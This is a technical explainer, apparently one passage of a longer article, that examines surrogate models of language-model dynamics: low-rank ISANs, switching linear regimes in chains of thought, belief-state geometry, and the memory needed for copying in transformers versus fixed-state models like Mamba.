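The proof requires the error ε to be about 1/d^C, where C is a large constant, which is much smaller than the error the researchers measured. In OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, raising the rank d from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, while the proof would require a hundredfold reduction even if C were only 1. Halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. Because of this gap, which Golowich and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem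 does not yet guarantee that anyone can learn OLMo2-1b this way.

They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the learned model produced readable but clumsy text, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". A single update matrix for a 4,000-dimensional state has 16 million entries, about twice the original model's parameter count. The algorithm does not store its result as full matrices like this, but the comparison shows that a low rank can save little space in a model this small.

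### How large a small state can be

For OLMo-7b, a state of 500 numbers sounds like a drastic simplification. However, an ISAN needs a separate 500-by-500 matrix for each token in the vocabulary:

500 × 500 × 100,000 = 25 billion entries

That is more than three times the 7 billion parameters of the model it describes, and the time-varying version needs a new set of parameters at every position. For texts of 50 tokens, the total is 1.25 trillion parameters. Replacing the changing rule with a fixed one does not reduce this total, because the construction stores the same matrices as blocks of larger ones.

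The rank of the extended logit matrix does not show whether a much shorter formula could generate all these matrices. Golowich and colleagues want a model simple enough for proofs and realistic enough to yield testable predictions about language models. They do not offer the ISAN as a replacement that needs less compute.

The evidence also covers only short texts. Each history has at most 200 characters and each future at most 150, which together come to fewer than 100 tokens of ordinary English. A longer text may require more state, for example if the model has to copy a passage from it.

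The measured errors also don't show how well a 500-number surrogate would do on its own. The researchers fitted the low-rank table to the same histories and futures they tested it on, with separate columns for each future. A running ISAN would have to produce those columns by multiplying its update matrices one token at a time. If the rank is exact, the equivalence theorem guarantees that this works. With approximate matrices, an error at one token would carry over to the next and could grow, and nobody appears to have measured how quickly such errors grow in a model the size of OLMo-7b.

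## Reasoning modelled as switching between linear regimes

An ISAN needs a separate matrix for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a switching linear dynamical system has only a few linear rules, called regimes, and switches between them at random. Researchers have fitted such systems to chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, using one time step per sentence.

Suppose the state is a single number x, and there are two regimes:

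regime A: next x = 0.5x + 2

regime B: next x = 0.5x − 2

At each step, regime A moves x halfway towards 4, and regime B moves it halfway towards −4. The system switches regimes with probability 0.1 per step. If x is 2, A gives 3 and B gives −1. Averaging the two rules gives a prediction of 1, which is 2 too low under A and 2 too high under B. When the errors of a single linear rule form separate clusters like this, several rules may fit better.

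### Four regimes in 40 dimensions

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected chains of thought from eight open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence. Their corpus has about 9,800 chains and 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next, so the average chain contributes only about four steps. They built their surrogate as follows:

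1. They discarded steps in which the hidden state moved less than a set distance, which they regard as jitter.
2. They found the 40 directions along which the hidden states vary most. These contain about half of the total variance.
3. They fitted one linear rule that predicts the next hidden state from the present one. Its R² was about 0.51.
4. They examined the errors, which formed several clusters, and described them with four bell curves. Statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured four.
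5. They fitted a switching system with four regimes, using an algorithm that alternates between estimating which regime was active at each step and refitting each regime's rule.

The resulting update equation is

next h = h + V(M · Vᵀh + b) + noise

Here h is the hidden state, and Vᵀh is its list of 40 coordinates. M, a 40-by-40 matrix, and b, a list of 40 numbers, predict how those coordinates change. V converts the change back to the full hidden state. M, b and the spread of the noise depend on the active regime, and a four-by-four table gives the probabilities of switching between regimes. In regime A of the example above, M is −0.5 and b is 2. The four versions of M and b contain about 6,600 numbers in total, so this surrogate has a short update rule as well as a small state.

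On chains that they had not used for fitting, Carson and Reisizadeh report an R² of about 0.68. In a comparison with simplified versions, they give the same model 0.74:

| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all directions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes that each add only a constant | 0.35 |

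The rise from 0.58 to 0.74 is the fairest measure of what switching adds, because those two versions differ only in the number of regimes.

The researchers suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, composing an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a loop, but they did not check this by labelling the sentences. Since the corpus pools eight models and several kinds of question, some clusters may reflect differences between models or tasks rather than phases of reasoning.

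### What a copy of the last state would score

Carson and Reisizadeh do not report the "no change" baseline, also called persistence, which predicts each state by copying the previous one. Their other figures do put an upper limit on its score. If successive values of a single number have a correlation of 0.714 and the same spread, the best linear rule has an R² of 0.714², or 0.51, and copying has an R² of 2 × 0.714 − 1, or 0.43. For hidden states with many numbers, copying can score at most 0.43 when the best linear rule scores 0.51, provided that the mean and spread stay the same from step to step.

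The last row of the table gives a second estimate, from a version that adds a constant vector to the old hidden state. Copying is the special case in which every constant is zero, so it would probably score no more than about 0.35. The full surrogate does much better, so it has captured more than the hidden state's persistence.

However, the filter in step 1 makes copying look worse because it removes the steps on which copying is most accurate. Suppose that in half of the steps the average squared change is 0.2 times the variance, and in the other half it equals the variance. Copying scores 0.4 on all the steps, but 0 after the filter removes the half with small changes. Someone running the surrogate alongside a model would also not know in advance which sentences to skip.

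The 40 directions capture half of the variance. Outside them, the update equation copies the old state and adds noise. For their transfer tests, the researchers computed R² on the 40 retained coordinates alone. If the 0.68 was computed the same way and the surrogate explained none of the remaining variance, its R² for the whole hidden state would be 0.34. Directions with little variance can also affect the next token, and the study does not test whether the surrogate's states produce the right logits.

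It is also unclear which hidden states Carson and Reisizadeh use to estimate the surrogate's active regime. Their formula uses only the states so far, but the algorithm they name for this usually also uses later ones. Using later states could make the surrogate seem much better at prediction than it is. Suppose a number moves up or down by 1 at random. A model with one regime for each direction fits perfectly if the regime is identified from the move itself, but it can't predict any move in advance.

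### Transfer between models and tasks

To test how general the dynamics are, the researchers fitted surrogates to one model on one task and tested them on others. The tasks include school mathematics (GSM-8K), physical common sense (PIQA) and questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the surrogate gives the observed chains a higher probability.

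| Fitted to | Tested on | R² | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | 0.73 | 80 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Llama-2-70B, StrategyQA | 0.65 | 115 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 0.62 | 128 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Mistral-7B, GSM-8K | 0.48 | 240 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.37 | 310 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Gemma-7B, GSM-8K | 0.40 | 275 |
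| Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | Phi-3-Medium, PIQA | 0.28 | 430 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.71 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Mistral-7B, GSM-8K | 0.63 | 135 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Mistral-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.60 | 145 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Llama-2-70B, StrategyQA | 0.42 | 270 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Llama-2-70B, GSM-8K | 0.35 | 320 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Gemma-7B, BoolQ | 0.35 | 380 |
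| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Qwen1.5-7B, HellaSwag | 0.31 | 405 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Phi-3-Medium, TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 420 |
| Gemma-7B, BoolQ | Gemma-7B, BoolQ | 0.69 | 95 |
| Gemma-7B, BoolQ | Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 140 |
| Gemma-7B, BoolQ | Gemma-2B, BoolQ | 0.55 | 190 |
| Gemma-7B, BoolQ | Llama-2-13B, BoolQ | 0.33 | 350 |
| Gemma-7B, BoolQ | Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.29 | 415 |
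| DeepSeek-67B, CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-67B, CommonsenseQA | 0.74 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-67B, GSM-8K | 0.66 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CommonsenseQA | Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 0.45 | 255 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.36 | 330 |

A surrogate's R² falls by about 0.1 when it is applied to a new task on the same model. When it is applied to a different model family, R² averages 0.36, about the same as for the version that only adds a constant to the previous state.

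It is also unclear how the researchers applied one model's rules to another. A hidden state has 8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so the directions found in one do not exist in the other. If each model keeps its own 40 directions, the first direction in Llama need not match the first in Mistral. A rule such as "keep about 70% of each coordinate" would still transfer, so the scores between families may mostly reflect persistence.

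### Predicting a change of belief

In a separate experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh tried to predict when a model would accept misinformation. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B write chains of about 50 sentences on 12 themes, such as vaccination, and inserted misleading prompts into some of them. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score:

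belief = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Most scores were near 0 or 1. A surrogate with three regimes predicted the final side correctly for 88% of Llama's chains and 85% of Gemma's. In the results table, the corresponding figures are 55% and 52% for a single linear rule, and 68% and 65% for a small recurrent neural network, although the accompanying text gives higher figures for these baselines. A useful extra baseline would predict acceptance whenever a chain contains misleading prompts. If those prompts usually lead to acceptance, that rule could do well without any model of the dynamics.

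### Regimes before and after reasoning training

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) use regimes to compare base models with versions trained to reason. They study four pairs of Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and a broader exam.

They also take the hidden state at the end of each sentence, but from a chosen middle or late layer. They train an encoder, a small network, to compress each hidden state, instead of keeping the directions with the most variance. The encoder learns to place neighbouring sentences of a solution close together, and distant sentences or sentences from other problems further apart. They then fit a switching linear system to the compressed states and choose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good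 fit and penalises extra parameters.

Three measures describe the regimes. The effective number of regimes discounts those that the model rarely enters. The chance of staying is the share of steps on which the regime does not change. The third is the distance of the transition probabilities from uniform. With five regimes, for example, uniform probabilities would all be 0.2. If a regime continues with probability 0.8 and each of the other four follows with probability 0.05, the distance is 0.6.

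| Pair, base → reasoning | Effective regimes | Chance of staying | Distance from uniform | Chance of staying − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

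Harrasse and colleagues regard the increase in distance from uniform as their most consistent finding and take it to mean that reasoning training makes the transitions more differentiated. But the last column, calculated from the other two measures, almost reproduces the increase. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than average, the distance equals the chance of staying minus the average chance, which is one divided by the number of regimes. With five regimes and an 80% chance of staying, this condition always holds, because the other four transitions share the remaining 20% and none can exceed the average of 20%. The measure therefore carries almost no information about which regime follows which. It rises for Llama because regimes last longer, and for the two smaller Qwen models because they have more regimes.

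Both quantities depend on how the analysis is done. The BIC supports more regimes when it has more data, and reasoning models tend to write longer chains. The researchers also prove that splitting a regime into identical copies leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the measured chance of staying in a regime. To hold the number of regimes fixed, they fitted five to both versions of two Qwen models, using only problems that both versions solved. The average stretch in one regime rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences in the 1.5B model and from 2.9 to 8.7 in the 14B model. This is better evidence of persistence, but none of their controls adjusts for sentence length, and a model that writes shorter sentences would need more of them to cover the same phase. When the researchers themselves trained a Llama base model on reasoning text, the chance of staying fell.

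The regimes are somewhat related to the stages of the reasoning, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. Another language model labelled each sentence with its stage. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work.

### Tests of memory and order

If the probabilities for the next regime depend only on the present one, the transition probabilities over two sentences can be calculated from those over one. In the two-regime example, the chance of being in the same regime two steps later should be 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Harrasse and colleagues squared the fitted table of transition probabilities and compared the result with the transitions they counted over two sentences. For reasoning models, the mismatch was well below that of shuffled sequences, but the results for base models were more mixed.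 This comparison is stronger evidence that order matters than that one step of memory is enough. In a second test, a model with one step of memory had a better BIC than one with two in most runs on reasoning models.

Another control, which shuffled the sentences of each chain before fitting the regimes, showed that the regimes depend on sentence order. On GSM8K, the 14B reasoning model's average stretch in one regime fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences. With the sentences in their real order, the switching system's R² was 0.04 to 0.12 higher than that of a single linear rule across the reported settings. After shuffling, it was lower in every case.

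The encoder could have created some of the persistence, since it learns to put neighbouring sentences close together. To test this, the researchers retrained it with random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same solution. Regimes still lasted longer in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The predictive results fit less well with the idea that reasoning training produces stronger regimes. The switching systems' gain over a single linear rule was larger for the base model in all six cases where the paper lists it. The switching systems also predicted base models better overall, with an R² of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models. When the researchers applied each system to the other model in the pair, the base model's system had an R² 25% lower than that of the reasoning model's own system. In the other direction, the R² was 17%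 lower. The researchers conclude that reasoning training reorganises dynamics that the base model already has.

### Swaps, transplants and pruning

To test whether the regimes are more than labels, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them among the regimes. Accuracy fell substantially, and more in later layers. They describe this as a causal intervention, but it changes only the surrogate. Shuffling the rules should reduce accuracy in any switching system whose rules differ.

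The transplant experiment does intervene in the language model. Every 20 tokens, the researchers encoded the base model's hidden state and found the nearest regime of the reasoning model. They looked up which regime was most likely to come next and added a small vector to push the hidden state towards it. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the 1.5B Qwen model solved 60% of its 50 GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts. In the other five settings, the share was 22% to 46%.

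The baseline is zero by construction, so these figures overstate the effect. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and the problem will then enter the test. With eight new attempts and no push, the model has a 57% chance of solving it at least once. Isolating the effect would require giving the untouched model eight new attempts too, and trying random pushes of the same size.

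The researchers then used the regimes in a method called PrefixGuard, which selects promising chains from the reasoning models. PrefixGuard starts four chains and stops each at a quarter of the token budget. It gives lower scores to chains that have spent time in regimes associated with wrong answers, and keeps the chain with the highest score. It then completes this chain, generates some restarts, and picks a final answer. The comparison method, self-consistency, generates several complete answers and takes the most common one.

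PrefixGuard did better than self-consistency in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, came from a set of only 21 problems on which self-consistency's results varied widely between runs. On one GSM8K set the gain was 0.5 points, and on the 14B model's broader exam PrefixGuard scored 2.1 points lower. PrefixGuard learns from earlier chains which regimes lead to wrong answers, while self-consistency does not. A simple classifier trained on the same hidden states and outcomes would be a closer comparison, and would help show whether the regimes themselves are useful.

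### How nearby chains of thought separate

Both surrogates predict only the next sentence's hidden state in their main tests. Predicting a longer stretch is harder because small differences can send a chain of thought down another path. In a standard chaotic system, two nearby trajectories separate at an exponential rate:

distance after t steps = initial distance × e^(λt)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If it is 0.1 per token, a distance of 0.0001 takes 69 tokens to grow to 0.1. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by 23 tokens.

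Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate this exponent from pairs of disturbed and undisturbed runs, which separate abruptly at the first different token. Before that token, the distance between their hidden states may shrink, giving a negative exponent. After it, the distance soon levels off. An exponential curve generally fits this pattern poorly, so they could not obtain a reliable overall exponent. They also measured how many tokens pass before the first difference, which varies widely between pairs.

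One experiment tested how a disturbance to the prompt reaches later tokens by limiting how many tokens attention could cover. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With medium-length windows, the runs often produced identical tokens until the disturbed prompt was out of reach, and then stayed together. With long windows, they also separated, but later than with very short ones.

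One token's hidden state is not a full state, so the researchers got clearer results by averaging over 16 tokens or using sentence vectors. Both switching surrogates use only one token's hidden state per sentence. If two chains have similar vectors at a full stop but different earlier text, the surrogate can only model the difference in what follows as noise.

Even a perfect switching model can predict only a limited way ahead. In the two-regime example, if x starts at 4 in regime A, the average forecast is 4 after one step, 2.1 after five and 0.7 after ten. But x is usually near 4 or −4, so it rarely takes the value forecast for step ten. The model can still give the correct probability of each regime. Consistent with this, Carson and Reisizadeh found that simulated chains match real ones in the typical size of their jumps and in the share of time spent in each regime. A surrogate can reproduce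 these statistics without predicting any particular chain.

### Tracking the distribution over answers

Two chains of thought can differ in every sentence and still lead to the same answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, therefore track which answers remain likely instead of tracking hidden states. They stop a chain at selected points, have the model complete it many times from each point, and count the final answers, which requires only the model's outputs.

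Suppose a model is choosing between the answers 12 and 18. In one reasoning chain, the probability of 12 goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. In another, it goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and back to 0.8. The model's uncertainty is the same at each point in both chains, so measuring uncertainty alone can't show that the model changed its preferred answer only in the first.

The researchers summarise each path by how many answers remain plausible, how often the leading answer changes, how far the probabilities move in total, and when they settle. They also classify how chains succeed or fail, including "rescues", where the correct answer starts behind but leads at the end, and "escapes", where it leads at first but later loses the lead. Across 16 open models and four benchmarks, models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of these types.

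Any surrogate can predict these paths only to a limited extent, because the probability of an answer at one point is already an average over everything the model might write next. If the model gives 18 a probability of 0.4, the next sentence might raise it to 0.9 with probability 1/3 or lower it to 0.15 with probability 2/3, and the average is still 0.4. As long as the model writes the chain and the completions with the same settings, the expected change is always zero. No set of regimes can then achieve a lower expected squared error than a forecast of "no change" without seeing later text. Regimes could still help to predict the size of the next change.

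Researchers estimate these probabilities from a limited number of completions, which adds sampling noise. With 20 completions, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the leading answer can appear to change by chance.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also measured how much the paths vary. Differences between chains written by the same model on the same task accounted for between half and nearly nine-tenths of the variance, depending on the measure, so the model and task leave much of an individual chain's path unexplained.

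## How much memory a task demands

A better method of fitting might improve the switching models of reasoning, but no method can make up for a state that is too small for the task. If a surrogate is in the same state after two texts, it will predict the same continuations for both. When the correct continuations differ, it must be wrong about at least one of the texts. An accurate surrogate needs a separate state for each group of texts that share the same possible continuations.

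The minimum size of the state depends on how many groups of texts it must distinguish, where two texts are in the same group if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. Merging the texts in a group loses nothing, much as merging states loses nothing in a lumpable chain. If there are N groups, the state must take at least N different values, which requires log₂ N bits. A source that tracks only whether a count is odd or even has two groups, so one bit is enough. A source that writes 100 random bits and then repeats them has 2¹⁰⁰ groups at the halfway point, so a surrogate needs 100 bits there.

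The number of bits differs from a surrogate's order. A real number can take infinitely many values, so a source with infinitely many groups may need a state of only two numbers.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. Its hidden state is its position in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each of the three positions. Researchers call these probabilities a belief state.

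| Text so far | The 0 is next | The 1 is next | The random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token has the same probabilities after "1, 0" as after "0, 1". But if that token is 0, the token after it must be 1 in the first text and 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the next-token probabilities could not tell the two texts apart. The source needs three states to produce its text, but an ideal observer predicting it passes through seven different beliefs.

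When a token x arrives, the observer updates the belief like this:

new belief = belief × T(x) / (sum of the entries of belief × T(x))

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the source, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Apart from the division, the update is linear, so a table of pasts and futures for this source has rank at most 3 if its entries are probabilities. A table of logits can have a higher rank, because logits are logarithms of probabilities.

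For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, Mess3 keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. After the text "A", the ideal belief is 85% for the first state and 7.5% for each of the others. After "A, B", it is 36%, 59% and 5%. Longer texts keep producing new beliefs, without end, and these form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Since the three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, two numbers are enough to specify it.

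The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per hidden state to predict text from Mess3. They fitted an affine map from the last layer's hidden state to the ideal belief. The map's mean squared error was 0.0004, a typical error of about 0.02, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fit was similar when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

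Mess3 is a lenient test because its next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that had learned only to predict the next token would have to represent the same information. The researchers therefore also used a source that outputs two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered these beliefs well from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the mapped points agreed much better with distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

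The minimum memory does not force a transformer to store beliefs this way, because a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and could recompute the belief whenever it needs it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-bit source perfectly without any linear image of the beliefs. Their result is therefore evidence about what training tends to produce. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention moves information within the space of beliefs.

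### Richer sources

Belief states become unwieldy when the source has many hidden states. In the board game Othello, every position allows different continuations, so a belief with one entry per position would need far more numbers than any model's hidden state has. A large state can be compact if it splits into parts. An Othello position, for example, takes only 65 entries, one for each of the 64 squares and one for whose turn it is.

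In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn such parts. They ran five small sources side by side, each with a three-dimensional state, and gave each combination of outputs its own token, making 432 tokens plus a start marker. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five sources. A joint belief over all 243 combinations of states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only ten. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the hidden states fell to about ten, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. A larger network with 480 numbers per hidden state, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

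Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the sources develop independently once the token is known. Otherwise they omit correlations. If two hidden coins always show the same side, a probability of 1/2 for each coin leaves out the fact that they match. When the researchers made their five sources dependent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and used more dimensions only later in training. The compact state also requires a more complicated readout, which has to multiply the probabilities from the five parts.

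These were small networks trained on the sources themselves. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave pretrained language models a prompt of 20,000 letters from an unfamiliar source. They tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 40 sources. The models had to work out the source's rules and track its hidden state from the prompt alone, and their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. Over the last 5,000 letters, a linear map from the activations at the best layer recovered the ideal beliefs about the source's state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

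A record of the last few letters would also allow a good estimate of the belief. In fact, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who uses only the last three to five letters, and the smallest model sometimes did no better than an observer who uses only the last one. The hidden states also contained information about the text that the ideal belief leaves out. Balcells and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by overwriting the part of the hidden state that the linear map had identified. The model's predictions stayed about as accurate as before when the replacement was an appropriate belief, but became much worse when it was an unrelated one.

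### The cost of copying

For some tasks, no summary is enough. A chat assistant that has to return a user's program with one line changed must reproduce the rest exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, and each calls for a different copy. The state must therefore hold

100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 1,560 bits

This would fit in 98 16-bit numbers, but the memory needed grows in proportion to the passage's length. A passage of 100,000 arbitrary tokens needs about 1.56 million bits.

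Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this count into a theorem about any model with a fixed number of possible states. If the passage consists of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D, then

probability of a perfect copy ≤ (number of possible states) / Dᴸ

Once the model has read the passage, everything it writes depends only on its state, so it can't produce more different copies than it has states. A 1,550-bit state is 11 bits too small for copying a 100-token passage, so the model can succeed at most once in about 2,000 attempts. The theorem doesn't limit the number of parameters or the complexity of the update rule.

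The memory limit also applies to surrogates that run token by token. An ISAN with 500 numbers in its state, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 8,000 bits, which is enough for about 512 arbitrary tokens. The texts used to test for low logit rank were too short to reveal this limit.

Ordinary prose needs less memory because it is partly predictable. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) measured an average loss of 3.09 nats per token, or about 4.5 bits, for Qwen3-1.7B on long books. A surrogate that predicted the text as well as this model could therefore store 100 tokens of such a book in about 450 bits on average, though the total would still grow with length.

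A transformer meets the requirement easily because it stores new keys and values for every token. GPT-2-large has 36 layers and 1,280 numbers per hidden state, so it stores about 92,000 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is nearly 1.5 million bits for each token, although 16 bits are enough to identify the token.

Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a transformer with two layers can copy long passages by a simple lookup. The transformer searches the original passage for the last n tokens it has written, then writes the token that follows them there. The method fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the passage. For 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and n = 2, the chance of such a repeat is at most 0.04%. A trained transformer seemed to use a similar method with n = 5, since its accuracy began to fall when the researchers planted repeated sequences of five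 or more tokens.

### How an ISAN can copy

Golowich and colleagues prove that an ISAN can copy. This is consistent with the theorem about fixed states because they build a different ISAN for each length. To copy n random bits, the ISAN uses a state with n + 1 numbers. The first n store the bits as they arrive, and the last is always 1. In the second half of the text, the readout for each position picks out the matching bit. Copying 100 bits therefore takes 101 numbers. If the same rule must apply at every position, their general conversion multiplies the size of the state by the length of the whole text, so copying 100 bits takes 200 × 101 = 20,200 numbers.

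An ISAN that changes its rule by position could also copy with two numbers, using the earlier trick of storing a whole text in the digits of one of them. It could store the bits 1, 0, 1 as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal. A value of at least 0.5 means the next bit is 1. After writing each bit, the ISAN doubles the number and subtracts the bit. The value goes from 0.625 to 0.25 to 0.5, which gives the bits 1, 0 and 1. The second number is a constant 1, which lets the linear rule add and subtract. Storing n bits this way requires n binary digits, so the memory still grows with the length of the text.

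### Models with a fixed-size state

Some language models, such as Mamba, have a state of fixed size. Engineers like them because the memory and the computation per token stay the same however long the text is. The copying theorem alone would allow these models to do well on quite long passages. For example, a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues therefore tested whether the models learn to use their capacity.

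They trained transformers and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters and were then tested on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for the lookup method, remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

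The order of the information also made a large difference. In one task, the models read a string and then a short key taken from it, and had to write what followed the key. The fixed-state models did badly on strings longer than those in training. But when the key came before the string, they did as well as the best transformer. A model that already has the key only needs to store what follows it in the string, so it has to distinguish far fewer pasts.

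Jelassi and colleagues then compared pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The Mamba models predicted the next token slightly better than Pythia transformers of the same size. The two types were about equally good at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba's answers got worse faster as the paragraphs grew longer. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba at copying ordinary text and at finding a number in an invented phone book with at least 70 entries. The largest Mamba never perfectly copied a 300-token string with its words in random order. These models are from 2023, but the comparison shows that a model with a lower average loss can still be much worse at recall.

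Engineers can also convert an existing transformer by replacing its attention with a fixed-size state and training the result to imitate the original. The theorem applies to the converted model too, because the theorem depends only on the size of the state. Conversion can preserve the facts the transformer learned in training, since they are in its parameters, but information from the prompt must fit in the state. The Mamba results suggest that average loss and short questions are poor tests of such a conversion, and that lookups in long prompts are a better one.

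### Why hybrids keep some attention

Many recent designs combine the two approaches, as Jelassi and colleagues recommended. According to Saka, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models use a fixed-size state in three of every four blocks and ordinary attention in the fourth. The fixed-state blocks, called Gated DeltaNet, store key-value pairs in a matrix. For each new token, a block looks up the value the matrix currently gives for the token's key, then adjusts the matrix to bring that result closer to the token's actual value.

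A small version with two-number keys and one-number values shows how pairs interfere. Suppose the block always makes the full correction. If it stores the value 4 under the key (1, 0) and the value 1 under (0, 1), the matrix is (4, 1), and the block can retrieve both values. A third token then has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. The matrix gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is 6.8 too low, so the block adds 6.8 times the key and gets (8.08, 6.44). The new key now gives 10, but the first gives 8.08 instead of 4, and the second gives 6.44 instead of 1.

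With keys of 128 numbers, the block could hold 128 unrelated pairs before new pairs had to overwrite old ones. Ordinary attention stores each pair separately, so the blocks that use it can still look up an exact name or number after the other blocks have overwritten theirs. A hybrid's memory therefore still grows with text length. If its attention blocks store as much per token as those of an ordinary transformer, its memory grows a quarter as fast.

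### Storing a text in the weights

A model can also store what it reads in its weights. Saka had models read a document in chunks of 128 tokens and took one step of gradient descent after each chunk, which made the model slightly better at predicting similar text. Each step changed only one matrix per layer, in the last quarter of the layers. The model could attend to about 2,000 tokens at a time. Saka restored the original weights after each document.

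The weight updates reduced the average loss on books by 5% to 8% in three ordinary transformers. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with 2,000 tokens of context and 3.091 with 32,000. With 2,000 tokens and updated weights, its loss was 2.922. The extra 30,000 tokens of context barely changed the average loss, so it is a poor measure of long-range memory.

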